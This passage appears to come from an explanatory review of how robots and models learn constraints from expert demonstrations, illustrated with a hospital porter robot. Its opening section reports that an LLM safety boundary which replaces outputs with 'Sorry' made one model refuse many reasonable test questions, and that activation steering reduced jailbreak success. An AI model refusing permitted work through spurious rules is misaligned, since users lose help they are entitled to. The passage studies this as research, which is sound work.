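The researchers compared two ways of using the learned boundary. The cruder one replaces the output with "Sorry" as soon as an activation falls outside it. The other, called steering, moves the activation back towards the safe region, changing it as little as possible, and lets the model continue. They measured the side effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge that contains almost nothing a safety rule should block.

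| Model | Original accuracy | Steering | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Guessing among four answers scores 25 percent, so with rejection Ministral did little better than chance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rejection of reasonable requests. Accuracy measures such rejections only indirectly, since it can also fall for other reasons, but steering with the same kind of boundary lowered Ministral's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A spurious constraint does much less damage when breaking it leads to a small correction instead of a refusal.

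The tradeoff is that steering protects less well than rejection. Steering cut the average success rate of nine attacks on Ministral from 55.8 to 3.3 percent, while rejection kept every attack below 1 percent. Steering also made some of Ministral's answers under attack incoherent, and one adaptive attack still succeeded every time against Qwen. The three models are small by 2026 standards, and only one showed the large drop in accuracy.

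### Treating unvisited states as unlabelled

The constraint player in Kim and colleagues' game labels everything the learner does as bad, including harmless actions and actions the expert also took. Positive-unlabelled learning is designed for data like this, in which some examples are known to belong to one class and the rest could belong to either. Peng and Billard (2024) use it in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* to infer constraints for robots.

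Their method treats every demonstrated state as allowed and every state from the learner's own runs as unlabelled. It then needs some examples of forbidden states, which it finds in two steps. A filter keeps only the runs that clearly beat the demonstration:

(1 − δ) × reward of the run ≥ reward of the demonstration

where δ allows for an inefficient expert, as in Chou, Ozay and Berenson's method. Among the states on those runs, the method marks as forbidden the ones whose average distance to the nearest demonstrated states is greater than a threshold d. A neural network then learns the boundary between the marked states and the demonstrated ones, the learner trains a new policy, and the process repeats.

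The filter would prevent most of the hospital robot's errors. If the robot earns 10 points per delivery minus one for each minute, the porters' five-minute trip earns 5. The four-minute trip through the theatres earns 6. With δ at 0.1, the allowance reduces this to 5.4, which is still more than the porters' 5, so the method examines the trip for forbidden states. After the same allowance, the five-minute trip through the west corridor scores 4.5 and the seven-minute trip through the basement scores 2.7, so the method ignores both and leaves those places open. At δ = 0.2, however, the theatre trip falls to 4.8, and the method also misses the real ban.

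The distance threshold, d, sets how far a state on a suspicious run must be from the demonstrations before the method forbids it. For example, porters might walk down the middle of a hall four metres wide, and a learner might find a faster run along the wall. Setting d to one metre can forbid harmless floor by the wall, but setting it to three metres would allow a real hazard there. Peng and Billard note that at d = 0 the method forbids nearly every state that the demonstrations missed, and they say that choosing the threshold can be tricky.

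It is harder still when the dimensions of a state have different units, such as position and speed. In that case, Peng and Billard rescale the data and mark a fixed percentage of the most distant states. This method always forbids some states, even if every run that passed the filter was harmless.

Some other positive-unlabelled methods avoid a distance threshold, but they assume that experts and the learner are spread over the allowed space in a similar way. Peng and Billard consider this unrealistic for many tasks, and the assumption would fail for porters who never use the west corridor. Their method needs only a clean division between allowed and forbidden states. In four simulated or robotic environments, it identified the constraint more accurately and led to safer policies than the methods they compared it with.

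### Putting a price on unfamiliar states

A learning algorithm can also discourage visits to unfamiliar states without classifying them as allowed or forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) take this approach with SafeQIL, a program they describe in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. SafeQIL learns Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and lowers them where the demonstrations offer no support, without ever producing an explicit constraint.

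A network estimates the probability q that a state came from the demonstrations. The learner then receives a mixture of the task's reward r and a penalty:

q × r + (1 − q) × ln q

If the task reward is 1, a state with q = 0.9 has a value of 0.89, one with q = 0.5 has a value of 0.15, and one with q = 0.1 has a value of −1.97. The program also penalises any estimate for an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value of a similar demonstrated state, so that a shortcut isn't rated higher merely because nobody has tried it.

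Papadopoulos and Vouros score each step separately, partly in response to Anwar and colleagues' method, which judges a whole run by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. Under that method, a run of 100 steps that each score 0.95 gets a total of 0.006, so it looks almost certainly unsafe. Scoring steps separately lets the robot cross a slightly unfamiliar stretch and return to familiar ground.

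The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated tasks. A person recorded 40 demonstrations for each task with a keyboard. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and with an ordinary learner that ignores safety. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average safety cost per run.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | Ignoring safety |
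|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

On the goal task, VICRL incurred more cost than the learner that ignored safety, which suggests that it missed real constraints. On the two car tasks, it cut the cost sharply but its reward was far below zero, as would be expected if spurious constraints restricted the robot. SafeQIL lowered the cost on every task, by between 30 and 92 percent, and avoided the largest drops in reward.

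SafeQIL still fell well short of the person at the keyboard, who never incurred any cost and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. The results also varied a lot between the three training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's average cost was 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

SafeQIL's balance between caution and reward depends on its components. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the part that trains directly on the demonstrations, the cost on the goal task fell from 34 to 8, but the reward dropped from 5.3 to −3.7. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45 and lowered the reward to 1.1. They acknowledge that SafeQIL can still be too cautious or too bold in areas the demonstrations cover poorly.

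Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations. Nearly all the methods generally got worse, even though more demonstrations should have reduced those areas. On the goal task with 320 demonstrations, SafeQIL's cost varied so much that its average plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than the same figure for the learner that ignored safety.

They attribute this to drift in the demonstrator's style, since the extra recordings came from later sessions on different days. The same person passed the same obstacles in different ways, and the learners had difficulty fitting the conflicting actions. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would compare 320 demonstrations recorded in one consistent style with 320 from several sessions.

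## Which real prohibitions leave no trace in expert behaviour?

The ban on the isolation ward can't be detected in the recordings, because the porters' quickest permitted route is the same with or without it. A learner that infers prohibitions from detours can find only those that make the expert's route slower.

### One limit that binds and one that doesn't

Suppose a porter likes to push a trolley at 1.5 metres per second, and the discomfort of walking at speed v is (v − 1.5)². The hospital sets a speed limit L. If L is 1.2, the porter walks at 1.2, which is as close to the preferred speed as the rule allows. If L is 2.0, the porter walks at 1.5 and the limit makes no difference.

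The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, named after three mathematicians, describe this kind of compromise. Write the constraint as g(v) = v − L, which must not be above zero. Under mild technical assumptions, the best permitted speed satisfies four conditions for some number λ, called the multiplier:

1. The speed obeys the limit: g(v) ≤ 0.
2. The multiplier is not negative: λ ≥ 0.
3. The multiplier times the constraint value is zero: λ × g(v) = 0.
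4. The slope of the cost and λ times the slope of the constraint cancel out: 2(v − 1.5) + λ = 0.

The multiplier measures how strongly the limit holds the porter back. At L = 1.2 it is 0.6, so raising the limit slightly would reduce the discomfort at a rate of 0.6 per extra metre per second. If the porter moves slower than the limit, g(v) is below zero, so the third condition requires λ to be zero. The constraint then drops out of the fourth condition, and the porter's choice solves the same equation as it would with no limit.

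| Limit | Porter's speed | Constraint value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A constraint learner infers the limit from the porter's recorded speed and known preference. If the speed is 1.2, the fourth condition gives λ = 0.6, and the third then puts the limit at exactly 1.2. If the speed is 1.5, λ is zero, and any limit of 1.5 or higher fits, as does having no limit, no matter how many more recordings at 1.5 are added.

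The same reasoning works for whole paths. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) shows when a learner can recover straight boundaries exactly. The learner must know how many boundaries there are and which recorded states lie on each. In a space with n dimensions, it also needs n independent states on every boundary, so two points are enough to fix a wall on a floor plan. In their simulations, Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points that brought the demonstrations into contact with the constraints, and they warn that inference can be inaccurate without such contact.

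The learner must also know what the expert wants. In their 2020 work on uncertain costs, Chou and colleagues gave the learner demonstrations that went around a box, with two sets of possible cost functions. The first set had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible. That explained the detour without any box, so the learner could not establish that any place was safe or unsafe. The second set had 20 unknown weights, all positive, and the learner recovered the box completely. The number of unknowns mattered less than whether any of the possible cost functions could explain the detour without the box.

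Another limitation of the KKT conditions is that they compare a path only with slight variations of itself. A porter's five-minute trip along the east corridor is better than any slight variation of it, whether or not the theatres are closed. The ban on the theatres therefore has a multiplier of zero, even though it is why the porter doesn't take the four-minute route through them. A learner has to compare the trip with that distant alternative to find the ban.

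Chou and colleagues prove that assuming the expert found the best path overall can reveal every unsafe state that the local conditions can, and sometimes more. In one of their examples, the stronger assumption establishes that a solid block of space is forbidden, while the local conditions don't, because an obstacle as thin as a line could explain the same paths. But the stronger assumption is easier to violate, since a porter may not know about a shortcut.

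### Three thousand trips for one rare violation

Real porters sometimes take poor routes, so a probabilistic learner can gain a little evidence even about places that the best route never touches. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, n compliant demonstrations multiply the likelihood of a ban by (1 − p)⁻ⁿ, where p is the share of nominal runs that would break it. To multiply the likelihood by 20, the learner needs

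n = ln 20 / −ln(1 − p)

| Share of nominal runs that would break the rule | Compliant demonstrations for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|
| 55.8% (operating theatres) | 4 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% (isolation ward) | about 800 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

A factor of 20 from 3,000 trips would raise the probability a learner assigns to a ban from 5 percent to only about 51 percent. A learner with Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold would leave the ban out however many trips it was given.

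The more efficient the porters are, the less the learner can infer about the isolation ward from their trips. If the penalty per minute doubles, only one trip in about 28,000 would go through the ward under the nominal model, and the learner needs about 84,000 compliant trips for the same factor of 20. In the limit of a perfectly efficient porter, p is zero and the evidence disappears, as it does when the KKT multiplier is zero.

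Small errors in the nominal model can also mislead the learner when events are rare. Suppose the model predicts that one trip in 1,000 will cross a harmless courtyard, but the true rate is one in 10,000. There is then a 74 percent chance that none of 3,000 trips will cross it, and the learner will treat this as twenty-to-one evidence for a ban that doesn't exist. A learner sensitive enough to detect prohibitions on things experts are rarely tempted to do will therefore also infer spurious ones, unless its model is accurate about very rare events.

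### What a safe demonstration can prove

A learner can work out which conclusions must be true instead of assigning probabilities. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) does this for an expert who took the best permitted path by a given measure. Any path that does better on that measure and obeys the known rules must then break the unknown one.

Hit-and-run sampling collects the paths that the expert declined. It starts from a path that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective, picks a random direction in the space of all paths, and moves a random distance in that direction while ensuring that the path still scores better and remains physically possible. Repeating this eventually samples the whole set of such paths evenly.

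A path that scores better than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its squares is unsafe. If it crosses ten squares whose status is unknown, it rules out just one of the 1,024 ways to label them, the one in which all ten are safe. The program therefore also changes short pieces of a demonstration and keeps the rest. If the changed path scores better and has only one new square, that square must be forbidden.

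A solver then looks for maps that mark every demonstrated square as safe and at least one square on every declined path as unsafe. To test whether a particular square must be unsafe, the program marks it as safe and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the square is "guaranteed unsafe". In this version, a square is "guaranteed safe" only if a demonstration passed through it. All other squares remain uncertain, including the isolation ward. This results in a missing constraint only if the robot's planner treats uncertain squares as allowed.

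Chou and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. At the start, 2²⁵ maps (about 34 million) were possible. The table shows how many remained possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the safe paths | Maps that also fit the declined cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

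The count of 256 means that the four demonstrations left eight squares unvisited. The better paths that the expert declined prove that six of these squares are forbidden, and that at least one of the other two is. More demonstrations can't show whether both are forbidden, because no task on this grid has a path that is better than the expert's and crosses only one of them. Both are in fact forbidden, so a learner that picks the smallest set of bans that fits the demonstrations would leave one out.

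Chou and colleagues prove that even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can establish that a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden area's edge, where Δx is the farthest the system can move in one step. To identify the unsafe state on a path that scores better than the demonstrated one, the learner must know that all the other states on that path are safe. The states just before and after it are then outside the forbidden area, so it can be at most one step inside. For a system that moves continuously, the learner can establish only that the edge itself is unsafe.

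If a closed ward measures 10 by 10 metres and a robot moves up to half a metre per step, the learner can prove at most that the outer 19 percent of the ward is off limits. With steps of up to 10 centimetres, this falls to 4 percent. The interior needs no separate ban if the learner finds the whole outer strip, because a robot that starts outside the ward can't reach the interior without landing in the strip first.

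Gaps in the strip are a bigger problem, and the cost function can create them. If the expert is minimising distance, walking straight along a wall is already the shortest option, so no shorter path cuts through the forbidden area. For this reason, the learner in one of their tests could not establish the forbidden area along its long straight edges.

The guarantee also depends on the grid and on how finely the program samples each path. In a test with a simulated car, some paths that scored better than the demonstrations crossed both the forbidden area and harmless squares that no demonstration had visited. The program wrongly marked some of those harmless squares as forbidden, which created spurious constraints beside the real one.

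### Knowing the shape of the rule

A learner can infer more if it knows what form the constraint takes. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes constraints as boxes with unknown sides. If two points are unsafe and the forbidden area is a single box, everything in the smallest box around both points must also be unsafe, including places deep in the interior. A point is guaranteed unsafe if every box that fits the evidence contains it, and guaranteed safe if none does. With this assumption, two demonstrations were enough to recover limits on a simulated quadrotor's rate of rotation around three axes.

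However, the assumption can make the learner falsely confident about areas it knows nothing about. Suppose it assumes that the hospital has one closed rectangle. The theatres must be part of it, and porters have walked through the corridors between the theatres and the isolation ward. No single rectangle can cover both the theatres and the ward without also covering those corridors, so the learner would classify the ward as guaranteed safe. If it allowed for two rectangles, the ward's status would be uncertain again.

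Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can't give a safe upper limit on the number of boxes, because the demonstrations may never activate some parts of the constraint. Their program can start with one box and add more until it explains the demonstrations, but this gives only the minimum number of boxes. If an engineer supplies a generous maximum, the guarantees hold, though they may cover little of the map.

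### Imagining what the expert turned down

The method by Zhang and colleagues that learns from imagined higher-reward paths is called Counterfactual KKT. It works on short stretches of a demonstration:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps and create 64 copies with random changes to the controls.
2. Use the learned model to predict where each copy would lead.
3. Add up the predicted reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state.
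4. Keep the copies that score higher than the expert's own controls do in the same model.
5. Train a neural network to rate the kept copies as forbidden on average.

The estimate in step 3 prevents a copy from looking good just because it collects reward early and ends up in a bad position. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the model and estimate are exact, every kept copy must break the constraint somewhere. Those conditions don't hold exactly in practice, so they checked the copies against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks and found that 92 to 100 percent of the kept copies contained a real violation. In the worst case, though, a quarter of the individual states in these copies were permitted, and the training pushed the network to forbid them too.

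The other half of the method applies simplified KKT conditions to the demonstrations. The researchers tested each half separately by counting how many steps in a set of imperfect runs the learned rule would allow.

| Task and constraint | Truly allowed | KKT conditions only | Imagined alternatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
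| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT conditions alone produced an overly permissive rule in four of the five tasks, as one would expect from training only on permitted behaviour. The imagined alternatives alone produced a rule that rejected everything. Combining the two came closer to the truth on average, but the result was too restrictive in every task.

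Robots trained with the combined rule broke the true constraint less often than those trained with ICSDICE, the main earlier method in the comparison, which also learned from runs that might have contained violations. The reduction ranged from 35 percent for the half-cheetah to 97 percent for the ant with a speed limit, whose violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand. In the four mazes, a planner using the new method's maps spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden space, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Violations were still common in some tasks, such as the walker's, where it exceeded its speed limit in 74 of every 1,000 steps.

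These good results are for constraints that restrict how the robot can earn reward, as all five robot constraints do. The ant and the walker earn reward for speed, which two of the constraints limit. Running faster also tends to move the joints faster. The half-cheetah earns reward for running in either direction, so a barrier behind it blocks one way to earn reward.

A trip through the isolation ward takes nine minutes instead of five, so an accurate model would score no imagined trip through it above the porter's, and the method would keep none of them. This doesn't show whether the ward is forbidden, because only a path better than the porter's must break a rule. A worse one may be permitted or forbidden. The neural network will still return a number for the ward, but with no evidence about the ward, that number will depend on how the network extrapolates from the theatres and corridors.

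### Why the expert's behaviour is silent

The ban on entering the isolation ward leaves no trace because the porters have no reason to go there. The move up and left that Scobee and Sastry's learner never ruled out was a similar case, since it led away from the goal. Such prohibitions stay hidden only while the incentives stay the same. If the hospital opened a lift on the far side of the ward, the ward could become a shortcut, and the porters' detours would reveal the ban within a few trips.

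A prohibition the expert would like to break can also leave no trace if a stricter one applies. Suppose the trolley tips over in bends at speeds above 1.4 metres per second, so the hospital forbids going faster than that anywhere, and it sets a limit of 1.2 on the wards. A porter who prefers 1.5 would go at 1.4 if that were the only limit. On the wards, however, the 1.2 limit keeps the porter below 1.4, so the multiplier for the 1.4 limit is zero. If the hospital suspends the ward limit at night, a robot that learned only from daytime rounds will speed up to 1.5.

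Papadimitriou and Li's algorithm can't find such a rule either. It adds boundaries one at a time and stops when a new one no longer makes the demonstrations fit the KKT conditions noticeably better, and a hidden boundary would not improve the fit.

A cautious expert stays below the limit, so the demonstrations don't show where it is. If the porter stays at 1.0 to be safe, a learner that assumes an efficient expert will put the limit at 1.0 and wrongly forbid speeds between 1.0 and 1.2. If the learner instead treats the caution as a preference for walking slowly, it has no reason to infer a limit. The same behaviour can lead to a spurious constraint or a missing one, depending on the objective the learner assumes.

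Something like this may have happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' simpler tests, where the learner was given the form of the constraint and had to find only one number. The simulated ant was not allowed to go below position −3, but the learner estimated the limit as −2.05. The method never excludes a demonstrated position, so the recorded ant must have stayed well above the real limit. Zhang and colleagues link the error to a demonstration that fitted the optimality conditions poorly. For the half-cheetah, which had the same true limit, the estimate was −2.98.

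Similarly, in tasks that involve touch, an experienced demonstrator can reveal less about a constraint than a beginner who keeps bumping into it. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with mechanical constraints, such as whether a part slides or turns on a hinge. The same recorded hand movement may fit either. Force measurements could help tell them apart, but demonstrations may lack the necessary contact, especially once people know the task well and stop exploring.

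Finally, the situation a rule covers may never arise. Suppose nobody may use the lifts during a fire alarm, and no alarm sounded during the month of recording. The porters might well have been tempted, since the lift is the fastest way down, but they never faced the choice. If one trip in 2,000 coincides with an alarm, and half of the porters on those trips would take the lift if there were no rule, the nominal violation rate is one in 4,000. The learner would need about 12,000 ordinary trips to multiply the likelihood of the rule by 20.

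If porters avoided the lift in five fire drills, the odds that it is forbidden during a fire would rise 32-fold, because each drill presents the choice directly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates part of this idea by estimating which uncertainty the existing demonstrations can't resolve. Someone still has to include fire alarms among the situations that the learner considers.

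## What do mistakes and noise in the demonstrations do to the learned rule?

The porters in the earlier examples obeyed every rule, and the recordings showed exactly where they went. In practice, porters sometimes cut through the operating theatres when they are late, and tracking tags sometimes report the wrong place. These errors can remove a real ban from the learned rule or add a spurious one.

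### When a real ban disappears

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards any ban that even one demonstration breaks. Suppose porters enter the theatres by mistake on 1 percent of trips, and 5 percent of trips normally cross a certain harmless square. The table compares the chance that the algorithm discards the theatre ban with the chance that no recorded trip crosses the harmless square.

| Demonstrations | Theatre ban lost to a slip | Harmless square never visited |
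|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 50 | 39% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 95% | practically zero |

With this learner, extra recordings make spurious bans less likely but make it more likely that a real one disappears.

Sensor errors can have the same effect even when the porters make no mistakes. Suppose the porters pass 30 centimetres from a theatre, and their tags' position errors have a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. Each reading then has a 2.3 percent chance of placing the porter inside. If a tag takes 20 independent readings per trip, 37 percent of trips will contain a false entry, and ten trips will almost certainly contain at least one. A learner that bans individual squares will lose the bans on squares along the wall, while one that treats "inside a theatre" as a single feature will lose the whole ban.

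A learner can allow for slips instead of requiring perfect compliance. If we change Scobee and Sastry's model so that porters break a real rule on 1 percent of trips, one trip through the theatres cancels the evidence from about five compliant trips, so the ban easily survives an occasional slip. But one slip cancels about 39 compliant trips if only 5 percent of unrestricted trips would break the ban. If 1 percent or fewer would break it, as with the isolation ward at 0.4 percent, compliant trips provide no evidence for the ban, because porters who were free to break it would comply at least as often.

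### When a harmless place looks forbidden

Suppose tracking tags lose their signal in a hall with metal walls, and the software fills the gap with a path through the next corridor. Half of all trips cross the hall, but none of the recordings show it. After ten trips, the recordings are about a thousand times more likely under a rule that bans the hall than under one that allows it. Random position errors would eventually produce a recording of someone in the hall, but this fault repeats on every trip, so more recordings strengthen the evidence for a spurious ban.

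An accidental detour can also mislead a learner that assumes demonstrators are efficient. If a new porter gets lost and takes the seven-minute route through the basement, the learner may conclude that the theatres and both corridors are closed. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's allowance for inefficiency, δ, would have to be at least 0.4 to prevent this mistake, since 7 / 1.4 is 5. But with an allowance of 0.25 or more, the learner already fails to learn the real ban on the theatres.

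Anwar and colleagues' method can magnify a small error because it multiplies the safety scores of all the steps in a run. If a glitch gives one step a score of 0.05, the whole run can't score above 0.05. Papadopoulos and Vouros also warn of the opposite problem, where a large reward makes a run with several doubtful steps look promising. In the exponential model, an extra reward of 0.7 makes up for a step with a score of 0.5.

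### Robots trained on demonstrations with violations

In 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of violations in the demonstrations. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so the researchers couldn't use recordings of people. Instead, they chose the constraints themselves, trained programs to obey them, and normally kept only the runs without a violation.

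Five of the environments were simulated robots. Three walking robots had to stay above position −3, and a swimming robot had to stay below 0.5. The fifth robot balanced a pole on a cart. The cart earned up to ten times more reward on the left but was not allowed to go too far that way. The researchers checked that a program not subject to these constraints tended to break them for extra reward, so the constraints did limit behavior.

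They compared four learners:

- GACL subtracts a penalty from the reward for behaviour unlike the expert's.
- BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's runs from the learner's.
- MECL uses the maximum-entropy method that Anwar and colleagues extended to neural networks.
- VICRL estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

To produce imperfect demonstrations, the researchers made the expert programs take random actions until 20, 50 or 80 percent of the runs contained a violation. As this share rose, the agents that learned from the runs broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply at 80 percent.

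These results suggest that violations in the data make the learned rules more permissive. However, random actions also make a demonstrator move badly, so the test can't separate that effect from the effect of breaking the rule. Even with compliant demonstrations, the half-cheetah broke its constraint in 40 percent of runs under MECL and 47 percent under BC2L.

Noise added to the robots' movements had a different effect. The learners generally tolerated small disturbances but did worse when the noise was large. Some noise reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, which the researchers attribute to stricter learned constraints. The benchmark therefore shows signs of both errors, although a lower violation rate is only indirect evidence of a stricter rule.

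The researchers left robustness to violations as an open problem. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still assumed that every demonstration complies, but a violation would affect the two versions of their method differently. In one version, an engineer supplies the form of the constraint and a solver finds a limit that every recorded step respects, so a single stray reading can push the limit outwards. The neural-network version adds a penalty for each recorded step that the learned rule forbids, but averages it over all the steps, so one bad step among thousands has little influence.

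### Two limits on the highway

The benchmark also includes a driving task with 3,041 scenarios built from recordings of German highways. The learner controls one car, while the others follow their recorded paths. One constraint limits the car's speed to 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other requires a distance of at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The researchers tried lower speed limits, but in many scenarios the car already exceeded them at the start. When they required a distance of 60 metres, even a program given the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance.

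The table shows the results when only one of the two constraints applied. Reward counts only if the car has not broken the constraint.

| Learner | Speed: runs with a violation | Speed: reward | Distance: runs with a violation | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

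GACL had the fewest violations but by far the lowest reward, partly because its car often left the road. With both constraints applied together, the learners' rewards fell markedly, but the violation rates stayed about the same.

Spurious constraints could cause this pattern by making the car avoid harmless manoeuvres. But a car with a perfect rule could also earn less, because two limits leave fewer permitted ways to drive. The benchmark adds to the effect because the car loses reward when it breaks either limit. If VICRL's car broke the speed limit in 24 percent of runs and the distance limit in 31 percent, and the violations were independent, it would break at least one limit in 48 percent of runs. It would then lose reward more often than with either limit alone, although neither violation rate had changed.

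A fair test of over-restriction would compare the car with one trained on both true limits and count the permitted situations that the learned rule forbids. The steady violation rate doesn't rule out missing constraints, since the rates were already high with one limit.

The benchmark's grid worlds give more direct evidence of over-restriction. On four 7-by-7 maps, most of the learned forbidden areas were larger than the true ones, although most of the learners' routes matched the expert's well. MECL and VICRL both penalise large constraint sets, but this helped only a little. The experts were programs trained on the true rule, so the learners could become too strict even without mistakes in the data.

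### Rules that allow occasional violations

The benchmark's researchers suggest soft constraints as one way to handle imperfect experts. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for learning soft constraints that limit the average cost over many runs.

Gaurav and colleagues' learner searches for a cost function that gives its own earlier policies the highest possible cost while keeping the expert's average cost within a fixed limit. One bad demonstration raises that average slightly but doesn't remove the constraint. They say that soft constraints can therefore account for sensor noise and expert violations.

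But the learned rule can permit the experts' mistakes. If porters cut through the theatres on two of every 100 trips, the learner can raise the penalty for entering the theatres only until the penalty from those two trips reaches the limit. The rule then allows the robot to take the same shortcut twice in every 100 trips, and its reward encourages this by favouring speed.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* instead gives each constraint a penalty, and uses the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. In the earlier table of routes to the surgical ward, one trip through the theatres in 100 would imply a penalty of about 4.8 minutes. If every other route took at least five minutes longer than the theatre route, the robot would take the theatre route. If porters made this mistake once in 1,000 trips, the penalty would still rise only to about 7.1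 minutes.

Whether that is acceptable depends on why the porter went through the theatres, which a recording of positions and times does not show. A porter carrying blood to an emergency may have made an exception that everyone accepts, and the robot should probably do the same. If the porter wasn't paying attention, the robot should never copy the trip.

Recording the purpose of each trip can help the learner tell random slips from exceptions to the rule. Suppose three of 100 trips went through the theatres, and all three were among the five emergency trips. If the violations were random slips, the chance of this would be about one in 16,000. The pattern would be strong evidence for an exception, but the learner could not find it without data on the purpose of each trip.

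The experiments in the soft-constraint paper hardly test this ambiguity. Breaking any constraint carries a penalty of 50 and a straight move carries a penalty of 4, so an expert would deliberately break a constraint only to save about a dozen moves. With the best setting, the method almost never added false constraints, even with few demonstrations. The paper doesn't report missed constraints, because demonstrations may contain no information about places far from any sensible route. Without those results, it is hard to tell whether tolerating violations made the method miss real constraints.

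A soft constraint also leaves someone to decide when a penalty is large enough to count as a ban. The paper converts each penalty w into a probability,

1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ) / σ))

where σ measures how much rewards vary. A penalty of zero gives 27 percent, while a penalty of 3σ gives 88 percent. In the tests with hard constraints, a cut-off of 60 percent worked best overall. Cut-offs above 70 percent produced fewer false constraints but matched the demonstrations less well. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user choose a confidence level for the inferred constraint.

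### Learning order from unreliable records

A missed event can also mislead a learner that infers rules about order. Suppose a robot washes at basin A and then enters room B, but the basin's sensor fails. The record shows an acceptable run with no wash, so a learner that treats the record as accurate must reject the rule that the robot has to wash before entering B.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, address this by listing every corrected version of each record that changes up to k facts, such as whether a wash took place at a given step. Their method then looks for the smallest formula that accepts at least one version of each acceptable run and rejects at least one version of each violation. The method lets the formula fail on a set share of the runs, up to a quarter in their tests.

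When k is 1, meaning that one fact in each record may be wrong, the missing wash no longer rules out the correct formula. But wrong formulas can also become harder to rule out. A formula that is too strict can pass if it accepts one altered version of a good run, and one that is too loose can pass if it rejects one altered version of a bad run. A record of ten steps with three facts at each has 31 possible versions if at most one fact is wrong, and 466 if at most two are.

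In one experiment, the true rule required the air conditioning to come on one step after a room was both hot and occupied. In three of four tests, the method instead learned that the air conditioning may run only when the room is occupied. This learned rule forbids cooling an empty room, which the true rule permits, and allows people to sit in a hot room with the air conditioning off.

Fahim and colleagues also tested six common types of rule. Comparing each learned formula with the true one shows errors in both directions:

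| True rule | Learned rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Once B happens, A must hold from then on | A must hold whenever B does | too loose |
| A must never happen | A must not happen at the first step | too loose |
| A must happen eventually | A must happen at the first step | too strict |
| If B ever happens, A must not happen before it | B must happen, and A must not happen before it | too strict |
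| If B ever happens, A must hold until then | B must happen, and A must hold until then | too strict |
| A never happens, or B happens with or after an A | A must happen, and B must not happen before it | both |

The second row is the most worrying for safety, because a permanent ban became a ban that applies at only one moment. Still, the older method used for comparison learned the opposite of the true rule in that test: that A must always hold. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary but conclude that their formulas are generally closer to the true ones. Their method was slower, taking up to 73 seconds in the air-conditioning tests, while the older one took less than nine.

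### Noise that the demonstrator plans for

Demonstrators who expect disturbances often keep a safety margin. If wind can push a drone half a metre off course, a careful pilot plans a path at least half a metre from any wall. A learner that doesn't account for the wind may infer that the wall is at the edge of the planned path and forbid the space between the path and the real wall.

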